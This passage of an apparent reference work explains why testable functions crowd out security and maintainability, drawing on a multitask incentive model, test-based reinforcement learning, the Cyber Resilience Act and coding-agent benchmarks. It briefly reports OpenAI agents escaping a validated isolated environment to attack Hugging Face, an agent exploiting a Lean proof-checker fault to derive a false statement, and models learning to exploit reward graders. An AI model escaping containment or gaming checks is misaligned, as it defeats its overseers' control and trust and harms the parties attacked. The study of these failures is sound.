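These figures weaken the simple contrast between testable features and untestable qualities. They fit Li and colleagues' finding that most security requirements in their dataset described functions or constraints on functions. A team can test a requirement such as "the password shall be valid for at most 30 days", so it cannot excuse leaving it untested by saying that security is untestable.

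But the result is narrower than the headline figure implies. A requirement can describe behaviour and still leave it unclear whether a system meets it. One specification demands that critical components restart after a failure "when feasible", and the researchers classed this as logical behaviour. Others set a mean time between failures, which is also behaviour but may take months of operation to measure. Wording affects the classification too, consistent with Glinz's point. "The system shall authenticate the user" counts as external behaviour, while "the system shall contain an authentication component" counts as internal architecture. In a pilot, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers had to rebuild their scheme, and two of the researchers classified every requirement together for the final version.

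The selection of requirements matters more, because the study could only classify what companies had written down, and it dropped the requirements that nobody could understand. Both steps favour testable requirements. A company that wants secure accounts will write "users must log in" and may never write anything about guessable links. Maintainability, with 24 entries, is the clearest case. Either these companies cared little about it or they had no good way to put it into words. One attempt, in the specification for a facility-management system, was to require that architecture and programming "guarantee an easy and efficient maintainability", which no tester could check.

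### Why functions come first

Chung and Leite call the emphasis on functions "lop-sided" and give three causes: software engineering is a young discipline, customers want a running system quickly, and qualities are soft. They add that a program's purpose, unlike a car's, isn't obvious from the kind of thing it is. Nobody who orders a car needs to specify that it must carry people, but software developers often work in a field they don't know and have to spell out the functions before they can build anything. They can build a first version without spelling out its qualities.

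Paech and Kerkow (2004), in *Non-Functional Requirements Engineering*, note that people can often state a quality only in relation to functions and an architecture that already exist. A response time, for example, has to refer to a particular function. Achieving the quality may then require new functions or a different architecture, which give rise to further qualities. Paech and Kerkow therefore recommend repeating the process several times. A project that runs short of time will complete only the first step, listing the functions.

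All this explains why qualities come late, but not why experienced people keep leaving them until last when they know from earlier projects what happens next. Looking at what these people are paid for helps explain that.

### A worker with two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard economic account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They modeled an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

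Suppose the online shop hires a programmer. Let t1 be the hours she spends on getting the agreed tests to pass, and t2 the hours she spends on work that no test covers, such as keeping the 30-minute limit for reset links in one place. Her effort has a cost to her, C(t1 + t2), which depends only on the total, so an hour of one kind is as tiring as an hour of the other. The shop pays a fixed wage *w* plus a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of measured progress. She chooses t1 and t2, neither of them below zero, to make this as large as possible:

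w + b × t1 − C(t1 + t2)

Whenever t2 is above zero, she can move an hour from t2 to t1 and raise her pay by *b*. Her total hours stay the same, so her cost does too. The same is true of each further hour until t2 is zero, so any bonus above zero, however small, removes all the unmeasured work. The size of *b* affects only her total hours, because she adds hours to t1 until one more would cost her as much as it earns, where C′(t1) = b. In the full model, the employer sees only a noisy signal of t1, but with a bonus of this simple form, the noise makes her income uncertain without changing how she divides her time.

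With a flat wage, *b* is zero, so she works the number of hours at which C is lowest. Holmström and Milgrom assume that this number is above zero, since most people will do some work without a bonus and would be bored doing nothing. How she divides the hours no longer affects her pay or her comfort, so she is assumed to divide them as the employer asks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let the programmer's cost of effort be C = ½ × (t1 + t2 − 4)², which is zero when she works four hours a day in total and rises if she works more or less. Let the value of the work to the shop be t1 × t2, so each kind of work is worthless without the other. The surplus is this value minus the cost of effort. Pay is not included because the programmer gains what the shop pays.

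| Contract | t1 | t2 | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bonus of 2 per hour of t1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The bonus makes her work 50% longer, but the shop ends up with nothing of value. Anyone who looked only at the tests would see three times as much progress and think the bonus had worked.

The result depends on the value function. If the work were worth 3 × t1 + t2, the shop would ask for four hours on the tests under a flat wage and get a surplus of 12. With the bonus, the worker would spend six hours on the tests, producing a value of 18 and a surplus of 16. So rewarding the measured task makes sense when the other task matters little. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the flat wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential, as in the table, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

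The sudden drop to zero also depends on assuming that the programmer has no preference between the tasks. If she instead takes some pride in tidy code, and each further hour of tidying pleases her less than the last, she will tidy until the pleasure of another hour falls to *b*. She will tidy less as the bonus grows, but she will still do some tidying if it is small. This seems closer to how programmers behave, and it explains how a team can keep decent standards under mild pressure to deliver features but lose them under heavy pressure.

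If a worker finds an hour of either task equally hard, an employer who pays for both will get both only if the rates are equal. Otherwise the worker will move all her hours to whichever task pays more. Equal rates are hard to arrange when the employer measures one task by counting passed tests and the other by a proxy.

None of the industrial studies recorded how companies paid or promoted their staff, so they do not test this model. The model does fit their findings, in particular that functions were planned carefully while work on everything else was unplanned. It also separates two effects of rewriting a quality as a testable requirement, which the behaviour study did not distinguish. The part that becomes testable moves from t2 to t1, which is a gain, but whatever the rewrite leaves out stays in t2 and now competes with a longer list of measured work.

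### Tests as the reward in training

Developers train coding models in a way that resembles the bonus. A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, including human-written code. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes attempts like those that earned a high reward more likely. When a program can compute the reward by a fixed rule, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the rule is usually to run tests and give a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

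Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used procedure, has the model make a group of attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the task is the password reset, and four of eight attempts pass the five tests. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt scores +1 and each failing attempt scores −1. One passing patch keeps the 30-minute limit in a single setting and another repeats it in four files, but both score +1, so the update reinforces both. If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much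 the patches differ in quality.

When a reward ignores quality, training favours whatever passes more often, so quality doesn't necessarily fall. Suppose half the attempts define a limit in one place and pass 50% of the time, while the other half copy it and pass 60% of the time. The copying attempts do five points better than the 55% average, so training will favour copying, although nobody wanted that. If the pass rates were reversed, the same reward would favour tidy code. Tidy code may well have the advantage on long tasks, where the model has to build on its own earlier edits, but it has little chance to help on a task that ends with one small patch.

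Laboratories can add other signals to the reward, and reports published in 2025 show that some did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used test cases to reward code. For the first version of the model, the company decided against using a neural network as the judge, partly because a model in training may learn to exploit it. For the later version, it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the text more readable and the results slightly worse. DeepSeek therefore accepted slightly lower measured performance to improve a quality, but it was a quality of the reasoning, not the code. Moonshot AI combined verifiable rewards with a model that grades answers against written criteria, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), but it used the grader mainly for open-ended work such as creative writing, and used tests for software tasks.

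*SWE-RL* (2025), by Wei and colleagues, largely at Meta, rewards a patch for its textual similarity to the one a human developer wrote, and runs no tests during training. If two patches are both correct, the one that more closely resembles the human's gets a higher reward. If the developer wrote careful code, the reward partly reflects that care. But textual similarity is a crude proxy for quality, since a patch better than the human's would get a lower reward for being different.

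These recipes are more than a year old and come from laboratories that publish their methods. We can't tell from them what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google reward in their current coding models. A grader for code quality would be an obvious addition, so today's models may not learn from tests alone.

The economic model also fits a language model imperfectly. The programmer neglects t2 because effort is a burden to her and she knows the terms of her contract. A model has no such burden, and training changes the model whether or not it represents the reward. The nearest equivalent is a limit on steps or answer length. Under a tight limit, a step used for tidying is unavailable for fixing a failed test, so the two tasks compete much as t1 and t2 do. Under a generous limit, a model could do both.

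The flat wage has no exact counterpart either, because reinforcement learning requires a reward. The closest option is to stop after the first stage, leaving a model that imitates human code. It would reproduce the functions and qualities of that code in roughly the same mixture, including the programmers' bad habits, but it would lack the problem-solving ability that training on tests adds.

Good habits from the first stage can survive the second. Many training procedures include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Much like the programmer's pride, this penalty preserves existing behaviour until the reward for changing it is large enough. The direct way to measure how much survives would be to give one model the same tasks before and after training on tests, and compare the quality of only the patches that pass.

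## Security: no finite set of tests can show that no attack exists

A laboratory or a client could add security tests to the functional ones, and these would catch some of the flaws that functional tests miss. A single successful attack would prove a system insecure, but the tests could never show that no flaw remains, because an untried attack might still succeed however many others had failed.

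### A search that people can trust only when it succeeds

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, express this asymmetry in mathematical logic. Let P be a program, x an input and s a number of steps. They write Viol(P, x, s) for the statement that P, after running on x for s steps, has broken a given security rule. Anyone can check such a statement by running the program for s steps, so each check ends. Two claims about the whole program are then possible:

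- An exploit exists: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s). For some input and some number of steps, the program breaks the rule.
- No exploit exists: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). For every input and every number of steps, it doesn't.

Logicians call the first form Σ1 and the second Π1. A true Σ1 statement has a finite witness, here the attacking input and the number of steps. A true Π1 statement has no such witness, because showing that one input is harmless doesn't show that the others are.

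Kang and Kim consider a procedure in which a searcher proposes attacks and a checker runs each one. The procedure returns "yes" at the first attack that works and "no" if the budget runs out first. The searcher could be a program that lists all inputs in order or a language model trained on every known exploit. A "yes" is always correct, but however good the searcher is, the procedure returns "no" for infinitely many insecure programs.

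Suppose the procedure were wrong about only finitely many programs. Somebody could list those programs in a table with the correct answers and have the procedure check the table first. The procedure would then correctly decide whether any program has an exploit. It could also be used to decide whether any given computation halts, by testing a program that first runs the computation and then behaves like a program known to be insecure. Assuming that running the computation neither breaks the security rule nor prevents the later violation, this combined program has an exploit if and only if the computation halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide halting for every computation, so the original procedure must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

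Even a search with no limit can't show that a program is secure. If it eventually tries every input, it will find any exploit that exists, but on a secure program it will run forever. Until it finds something, nobody can tell whether the program is secure or the search hasn't reached an exploit yet. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that its agents escaped in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

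Kang and Kim acknowledge that their note rests on known results, including Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They also address the objection that real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check every state. A machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states. At 300 bits, this already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a real machine has billions of bits.

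The theorem doesn't establish how often a failed search is misleading in practice. The infinitely many programs that the procedure gets wrong could all be artificial ones that nobody would write, and it might be right about every online shop in existence. Finding nothing is also stronger evidence that no exploit exists when the searcher is better. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its reset has an exploit, and hires testers who would find an existing one 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. With testers who would succeed 99% of the time, it falls to about 1%. But the success rate is hard to know, because a team can only measure how often testers find flaws that somebody has already discovered.

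Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if somebody has a proof of it, and they allow no degrees of assurance. That standard is reasonable for a theorem but too strict for a shop owner deciding whether to open, who has to act on evidence, much as a developer does with a softgoal.

### Proving that one program is safe

Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe against a stated rule. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property of the program's state that meets three conditions:

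1. It holds when the program starts.
2. No step of the program destroys it.
3. While it holds, the program has not broken the rule.

For the password reset, the rule could be that nobody sets a password for an existing account without logging in or presenting a valid link for that account. A suitable invariant is that every current password was set either at registration, by a logged-in user, or through such a link. This holds at the start, when there are no accounts. The prover then shows that each operation that can change a password preserves the invariant. However long the shop runs, its passwords change only through these operations, so a finite proof covers every possible history.

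A proof of this kind would satisfy the second part of the three-part test for a completion condition, since a finite amount of evidence settles the claim. Finding the proof may still take unlimited time, and some safe programs have no proof in a given mathematical theory. Even when a proof exists, Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains.

The program that checks the proof may contain an error. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several faults in its core. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a false statement in two ways. The mathematical theory behind the proof may also be inconsistent, and no consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This possibility is the least worrying of the four, because every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption of consistency and logicians have studied it for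 a century.

The other two are more serious for the shop. The rule may not express what people mean by "secure". An attacker who can read a customer's mail will present a valid link, and the proof will still hold. Or the deployed system may do something the mathematical model leaves out. If the model doesn't represent time, no proof about it can rule out an attacker who learns which addresses have accounts by timing the replies. The proof completes one precisely defined part of security, but people still have to judge whether it is the right part.

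### Measures that are easy to add and hard to remove

The asymmetry also affects the advice security experts give. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examines claims of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure" and concludes that no observation can refute them, whatever X is. Refuting one would require finding a system that is secure without X, but people can observe only that nobody has broken into a system so far. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because somebody could still guess his tomorrow.

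One successful attack on a system with X refutes the claim that X is enough for security, but no observation can show that X was unnecessary. New evidence can therefore give defenders a reason to add measures but not to remove them, and merely imagining a new attack also gives them a reason to add one. Any mistaken additions stay and accumulate.

Using a different password for every account, for example, is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from affecting another. But if people treat it as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,525 bits, of which 4,000 are for the passwords and about 525 are for matching them to accounts. Herley compares this to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. There is also no good way to decide which rules to drop first. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly on how important various pieces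 of advice were for ordinary users.

A defender might fall back on the weaker claim that X improves security without being necessary. Herley explains why defenders can still hold this claim even if people who use X suffer as many thefts as people who don't. X may matter only when another measure fails, just as lifeboats help passengers only if the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack X guards against may be so rare that a comparison would need millions of users over several years.

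Defining security by a number avoids the problem but limits what a test can show. If "more secure" means "withstands more guesses", a test can show that one password is more secure than another, but not whether thieves will take over fewer accounts. The Planguage target for unguessable links has the same limitation.

As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The shop might claim that, among customers whose passwords have leaked from another site, those who use a second login step lose their accounts less often. If a large enough comparison found no difference, the shop would have to give up the claim. Organisations can also drop a measure because it costs too much or because users ignore it, so the list of measures doesn't have to grow forever. Herley says that untested measures may well have value, and that waste matters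 less when the work is done only once, as with a formal proof. But a team that includes a security checklist in its definition of done should expect the list to lengthen, and a long list doesn't mean the work is nearly complete.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper argued for scientific theories and Imre Lakatos for mathematical theorems. On this view, a successful attack is a normal step in improving a claim. A claim that has survived many attempted attacks is worth more than an untested one, but a later attack could still refute it.

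### Stopping at a list, a budget or a date

Software has to ship, so practitioners settle for a goal they can reach, such as checking for every weakness on a list. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues types of flaw, and the OWASP Top 10 groups many of them into ten categories for web developers. A team can finish working through ten categories. However, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, sorted 79 CWE types using the 2025 edition of the Top 10 and had to add groups for those it didn't cover, including leaks through timing. An online shop that had dealt with all ten categories could therefore still reveal, through its response times, which email addresses have accounts.

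Another option is a penetration test, in which a client pays specialists to attack the system for an agreed number of days. This is the budgeted search of Kang and Kim's theorem, with a contract as the stopping rule. Any break-in the specialists demonstrate proves that an attack exists. A report without one is still useful, but it shows only that these specialists did not get in before the agreed time ran out.

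The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets a condition at release and duties that continue afterwards. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software on the EU market. The Act probably wouldn't cover the online shop's website, since it excludes websites that don't support the functions of such a product. If the shop sold a phone app, the Act would cover the app and any remote processing that the shop had built for it and that the app needed to work.

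Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to provide a level of security appropriate to the risks and to release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The second requirement is achievable because it covers only known vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can check the product and its components against the vulnerabilities on record and fix any it finds. But a researcher may publish a new vulnerability the next day, so the requirement fails the third part of the three-part test, that a settled requirement should stay settled.

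The Act deals with this by requiring manufacturers to maintain a product's security after release. Throughout a support period, they must keep a record of the product's components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and distribute the security updates. They must also tell buyers when the period ends. Article 13, as reproduced by Springlex, sets the minimum period at five years, or the product's expected time of use if that is shorter.

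The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. These reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The main obligations, including the conditions for release, apply from 11 December 2027.

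The manufacturer's legal duty to fix flaws thus ends on a set date, however secure the product is by then. A router may be no safer on the last day of its support period than on the first, and it may become less safe soon afterwards, when attackers find flaws that nobody is required to fix. The duty to report, however, continues after support ends, according to the law firm summary in Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

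### Features rebuilt from old vulnerabilities

A coding agent's run ends when it submits its patch, with no support period afterwards, so the patch has to be secure by then. Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark to measure how often agents' patches are secure. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and hardly review the code.

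SusVibes contains 186 requests for features in 100 open-source Python projects, covering the 79 types of weakness. In each case human developers had once written the feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. Zhao and colleagues constructed the tasks as follows:

1. They found a change that fixed a known vulnerability and also modified the project's tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable.
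3. They had one agent delete the code for the feature and another write a request for it, describing the missing function without mentioning security.
4. They had a third agent check that every line of the secure version followed from the request. If some lines didn't, they deleted a larger piece of code and wrote a new request.

The researchers used the tests that developers had added with the fix as security tests, and the project's earlier tests as functional tests. They kept a task only if the version without the feature failed both sets, the vulnerable version passed only the functional tests, and the fixed version passed both. Five software engineers then reviewed the security tests and revised those that depended on details of the original fix, so that the tests wouldn't reject a different but equally secure solution. About 20,000 vulnerability records yielded 186 tasks, which have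 on average 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests each.

Zhao and colleagues ran three agent frameworks with four models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent could run its code and had up to 200 steps. SWE-agent, an open-source framework, with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score on the functional tests. Its solutions passed them in 57.0% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests in only 11.8%. About 106 of its patches worked, and 84 of those were vulnerable. Across all twelve combinations, the share that passed both sets ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. A later comparison of thirteen models on SusVibes included models from 2026, so these figures don't describe the current state of the art.

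Two of the failures closely resemble the dangers in the password reset. In the web framework Django, an agent wrote a password-checking function that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version does some otherwise unnecessary work to keep the response time nearly constant, because an attacker could use a difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. In a library that keeps users logged in, another agent's code read a session's start time and maximum age but never used them to check whether the session had expired, so a stolen session would have worked indefinitely. In both cases the code performed the requested function correctly.

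Passing the functional tests, which averaged 67 per task, was little evidence that the code was secure, even though the agents had time to run their code and revise it. The results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had originally got wrong, so the humans' first versions necessarily score zero on the security tests. For the same reason, nobody can use the benchmark to estimate how much agent-written code is vulnerable in general.

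Models that did better on functional tests didn't improve equally in security either. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro passed the functional tests about twice as often as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To compare security fairly, the researchers looked only at tasks that all four models had solved and averaged over the frameworks. On these tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest on function, had the lowest rate, 18.3%. This pattern is consistent with training that rewards passing functional tests, but the experiment can't identify the cause.

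### What happens when the agent is warned

The agents in these runs had already received a general instruction to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger warnings with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent received the full list of weakness types, chose those most relevant to the task and considered them while writing the code. In the second, they told the agent which type of weakness the task involved. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

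| Instruction | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent chooses the weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Both warnings made working patches more likely to be secure, but fewer patches worked. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it gained about five secure solutions but lost thirteen working ones. Some of its insecure patches became secure, but some that had been correct and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and overlooked functional requirements or unusual cases. Because the agent attempted each task only once, part of the small gain in secure solutions may be chance.

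The second warning is more telling because it named the type of flaw to avoid, which a real client could rarely do. Even then, almost three quarters of the agent's working patches contained that type of flaw. When the agent had to choose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, although the task usually had one, and still missed the right one in at least a third of cases. A general statement of the quality therefore helped only a little, as one would expect if the hard part is seeing how a known type of weakness could arise in a particular piece of code.

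BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on writing the server side of web applications in several programming languages and frameworks. It combines functional tests with security tests and attacks designed by experts, and it covers 13 types of weakness.

In both benchmarks, a failed security test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A patch that fails is vulnerable, provided that the test checks security and not some detail of the original fix. A pass rules out only the attacks that somebody thought to test. In SusVibes these are mostly attacks on the one type of weakness that the developers had fixed years earlier, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to cover every way of exploiting the code. The 11.8% of solutions that passed both sets of tests may contain other vulnerabilities, including some that nobody has yet found in the human-written version.

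## Maintainability: the cost appears only when the software is changed later

A badly structured password reset does the shop no harm until somebody has to change it, which may be next week or never, whereas an insecure one does harm when somebody attacks it. Yet most of the money spent on software goes on changing it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by Barry Boehm in which maintenance made up around 70% of the total cost.

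### An average over requests that nobody has made yet

The 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), who use the standard's overall definition in *Echoes of AI*, argue that the time a developer needs for a change is a useful proxy, since more maintainable code should take less effort to change. Extending their idea from one change to all future changes gives the following formula, which is this reference's own:

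M(c) = Σ P(r) × K(c, r)

Here *c* is the delivered code and *r* is one possible sequence of change requests over the life of the software. P(*r*) is the probability of that sequence, and K(*c*, *r*) is the cost of making those changes to the code. The sum runs over all possible sequences, so M is the expected cost of future changes, and code with a lower M is more maintainable.

Suppose the online shop can choose between two versions of its checkout. Version A keeps the discount rules in one table but assumes a single currency. Version B scatters the discount rules but stores a currency with every price. The hours are invented.

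| Request | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Change a discount rule | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Add a second currency | 130 hours | 10 hours |

The shop expects to change its discount rules twelve times. If *p* is the probability that it will also start selling abroad, the expected time for all the changes is 12 + 130*p* hours for version A and 72 + 10*p* for version B. Version A is expected to take less time than version B if *p* is below one half, and more if *p* is above. An inspector couldn't tell which version is more maintainable even by reading every line of both, because *p* depends on the shop's plans and customers.

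Reviewers can sometimes tell which of two versions of the code is easier to change by reading them. If a reset stores its 30-minute limit in one place, changing the limit takes less work than if four files repeat it, and other changes probably take no more. A reviewer can therefore object to the four copies without predicting future changes. But the reviewer can't tell how much extra work the copies will cause, or whether the rest of the code is maintainable enough.

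K also depends on who makes the change, since a newcomer or a coding agent may struggle with different things than the programmer who wrote the checkout. The delivered code therefore only partly determines the costs in the formula, and it does not determine the probabilities.

### Continuing change and technical debt

People keep requesting changes to software for as long as they use it. Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360, formulated this as a law of software evolution, the law of continuing change. In his 1980 version, a program that reflects some part of the real world must keep changing or become less and less useful. A tax calculation, for example, becomes wrong when parliament changes the rates. Under his law of increasing complexity, a program's structure deteriorates as people change the program, unless they do extra work to maintain or improve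 the structure.

Together the two laws imply that a team has to keep working on maintainability, because each new request will require another edit, and each edit may make later ones harder. The laws are generalisations from the histories of particular systems, though, and the second allows that a team may keep complexity down by doing enough tidying.

In a 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, Ward Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. If the team doesn't, the time developers lose to code that isn't quite right is the interest. The comparison gave this problem its usual name, technical debt, which engineers now also use for the shortcuts themselves.

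Technical debt, unlike a bank loan, has no stated balance or interest rate. Borg and colleagues quote a later definition of it as "an actual or contingent liability". If the shop closes before anyone changes the reset, the four copies of the limit will never cause extra work. A team can therefore also take on too little debt, for instance by spending a month preparing for a second currency it will never need.

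### Measuring the code instead of the cost

Since nobody can measure M at delivery, tools measure the structure of the code as a proxy. The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It represents a function as a graph whose nodes are blocks of code and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. With *E* edges and *N* nodes, the complexity of one function is:

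CC = E − N + 2

For ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A function that checks whether a reset link exists, has expired or has already been used makes three decisions, so its complexity is 4. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 10 is too complex.

The number measures how many decisions a function contains, not how hard they are to follow. Three checks in a row score the same as three nested checks, although most people find the nested ones harder to read. A plain list of twenty countries with a shipping rate for each can score 20 or more and still be easy to change. Repeating the 30-minute limit in four files doesn't affect the score, because only decisions are counted.

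The Maintainability Index, which Oman and Hagemeister proposed in 1992, combines several measures. One common version is:

MI = 171 − 5.2 × ln(V) − 0.23 × CC − 16.2 × ln(L)

V is the average Halstead volume of a module, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. CC is the average cyclomatic complexity and L the average number of lines. A higher score is supposed to mean more maintainable code. The coefficients come from fitting the formula to engineers' ratings of a few systems in the early 1990s.

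The formula gives far more weight to length than to complexity. If the average complexity doubles from 10 to 20, the index falls by 2.3 points. If the average length doubles, it falls by 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11 points, even before counting the change in V. Because the formula uses averages, a programmer can also raise the score by adding many tiny functions while leaving one terrible function untouched. Like cyclomatic complexity, the index is hardly affected by the four copies of the limit.

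### Agents that have to extend their own code

Most tests of coding agents end after one patch, so the agent never has to work with the structure it chose. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to keep extending their own code. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier conversation.

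One problem requires a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to search only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If the problem had ended at the first checkpoint, that decision would have caused no extra work.

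The specifications describe only what the program must do at its command line or programming interface and leave its internal structure to the agent. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests. To pass a checkpoint under the strict rule, the code must pass all the tests for the new features and from earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two properties of the code after each checkpoint. The first, structural erosion, is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They give each function *f* a mass, where SLOC is its number of source lines:

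mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process order | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Check discount | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Print receipt | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the first function exceeds the limit, so erosion is 200 / 232, or about 0.86. If a programmer split that function into three with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, erosion would drop to zero. It would do so whether the split improved the code or left the three pieces so entangled that nobody could change one without changing the others.

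The second property, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or repeat other code) / (all lines)

A line that meets both conditions counts once. The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, drawing on recognised good practice, complaints on social media and verbose code they had observed.

SlopCodeBench tested 15 models, mostly in the command-line tools that the models' own developers provide. The agents had two hours per checkpoint and no limit on steps or spending. None solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict result, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed 66.8% when only the core tests counted, which cover functions that the specification explicitly mentions or shows. Most of the agents' code therefore worked only in part, so SlopCodeBench is weaker evidence than SusVibes that agents satisfy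 the functional check while neglecting a non-functional quality.

Erosion increased from start to end in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity increased in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had replaced a standard library call for reading command-line options with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

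For comparison, the researchers took 473 Python projects from GitHub and sampled up to 30 changes from the history of each.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Erosion rose in barely more than half the human projects, so by this measure the decline Lehman described is far from universal. Agents' code and human code also differ much more in the levels measured than in how often verbosity rose. When verbosity did rise, it generally rose more slowly in the human projects, though a step between two sampled changes isn't the same amount of work as a checkpoint.

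### Does erosion make the next change dearer?

The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. Cost measures maintainability more directly than any property of the code does. But the programs had also grown, and the later features may have been harder. Separating these causes from the effect of poor structure would require giving agents the same final request on a well-structured version of the same program. SlopCodeBench doesn't allow this comparison because it deliberately never replaces the agent's code with a better version.

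Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion, a measure designed to detect bad structure, predicted results at the next checkpoint in the benchmark. Its correlation with the next pass rate was practically zero (−0.018). Its correlation with the next cost was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the number of lines. Changing the complexity limit or the weight given to length didn't make erosion a good predictor. The measure may still capture something that would matter to a human reader or over a longer series of changes.

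These correlations also suggest that low erosion does little to help an agent pass later tests over three to eight checkpoints. Training on tests alone might therefore do little to teach a model to avoid erosion, even on long tasks.

The comparison with human projects has weaknesses too. The human developers didn't attempt the 36 problems, and the agents' programs were new, while many of the GitHub projects were mature. But erosion differed little with popularity, averaging 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. The researchers ran only the Python version of the benchmark. They also designed both measures themselves, partly from habits they had already noticed in agents' code, which makes a high verbosity score for agents less surprising.

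Mean erosion was 0.49 for GPT-5.5 but 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, so the results for "agents" in the table above are averages over models that behave quite differently. Later models may differ again, because Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models.

### Telling the agent to write clean code

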